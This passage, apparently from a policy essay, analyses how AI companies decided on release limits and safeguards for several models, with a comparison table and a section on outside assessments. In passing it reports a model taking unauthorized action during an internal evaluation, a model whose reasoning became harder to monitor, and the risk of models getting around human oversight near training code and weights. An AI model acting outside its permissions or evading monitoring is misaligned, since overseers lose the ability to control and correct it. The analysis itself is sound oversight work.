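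Internal use can even be riskier than public release. Suppose customers give a released model 100 million tasks a day, and staff give an unreleased one a million. If weaker safeguards make an unauthorized action 100 times as likely per internal task, both models produce the same number of unauthorized actions. The internal ones also happen close to the company's training code, monitoring systems and model weights. The Hugging Face incident happened during an internal evaluation where the safeguards on OpenAI's public products were not fully in place. OpenAI concluded from later tests that those safeguards would have prevented it.

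OpenAI partly recognizes the problem in its own documents. It requires safeguards while it develops a Critical model, and its legal compliance processes cover some internal deployments where a model might get around human oversight.

### How far the criteria explain these decisions

| Case | Harm feared | Could anyone undo it? | Limits on access | Evidence | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
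| Opus 4 | Deaths from a weapon | No | Open to all, with weapons questions blocked | Dangerous ability not ruled out | Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview | Widespread cyberattacks | Partly | Selected organizations | A real jump in hacking ability, no adequate filters | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 | Cyberattacks and weapons | Partly for cyberattacks, not for weapons | Open to all, with risky requests sent to a weaker model | No universal jailbreak found, but AISI partway to one | Anthropic, then the US government for 18 days |
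| Astra | Attacks by users or by the model itself | Partly | Open to all, with advanced cyber work limited to testers | Critical ability, better behaviour, reasoning harder to monitor | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's pauses | Harm to outsiders during training and tests | Partly | Stronger isolation, later no live internet | Actual incidents | OpenAI |
| Model 2 | Harm through internal use | Depends on what staff let it do | Staff only | Some improvement on internal tasks | Anthropic |

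The companies blocked help with weapons and advanced hacking because the potential harm was severe, and left most other uses open. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, but stopped choosing users with Fable 5 once it thought it could filter their requests. Because the dangers of Opus 4 and Astra were uncertain, both companies strengthened protections before they had proof of them.

Whether harm can be reversed explains less about these decisions. Deaths from a pathogen are permanent, while companies can repair software and restore many damaged systems. A strict rule about irreversible harm would therefore have held back Opus 4 more firmly than Mythos Preview. Anthropic did the opposite, probably because it had a workable filter for weapons questions but not yet one for hacking.

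The criteria also don't explain the timing. Anthropic's evidence doesn't show why the filters on Fable 5 were good enough on 9 June, before AISI had finished looking for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release the model "both safely and quickly". OpenAI released Astra while it was still investigating why the model had become harder to monitor. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public that summer and had commercial reasons to hurry. That doesn't prove they hurried, because a company whose safeguards were ready would also have released its model.

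The export order fits the criteria worst. If Anthropic's comparison was right, the government shut down a model for 18 days over help already available from much weaker models. But officials had to act before seeing that comparison, and leaving a dangerous model in use might have been a much worse mistake.

Readers can learn little from these cases about the decisions neither company has described. Suppose two developers each make 40 difficult release decisions a year. One handles 36 of them carefully and the other only four. Each can publish four careful cases, and a reader who sees only those would think the developers equally safe.

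The cases that companies were less free to hide are therefore more informative. Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it, the government's order made Fable's suspension public, and Anthropic described Model 2 in a Risk Report that it had committed to publishing. These cases look messier than the planned launches, but the companies still supplied most of the details.

Outsiders would learn more if they chose which decisions to examine. In November, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire began assessments inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on the scope of the work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors could correct for OpenAI's choice of what to write about if they are allowed to pick an ordinary internal model that OpenAI had never planned to write about, and to publish what they find.
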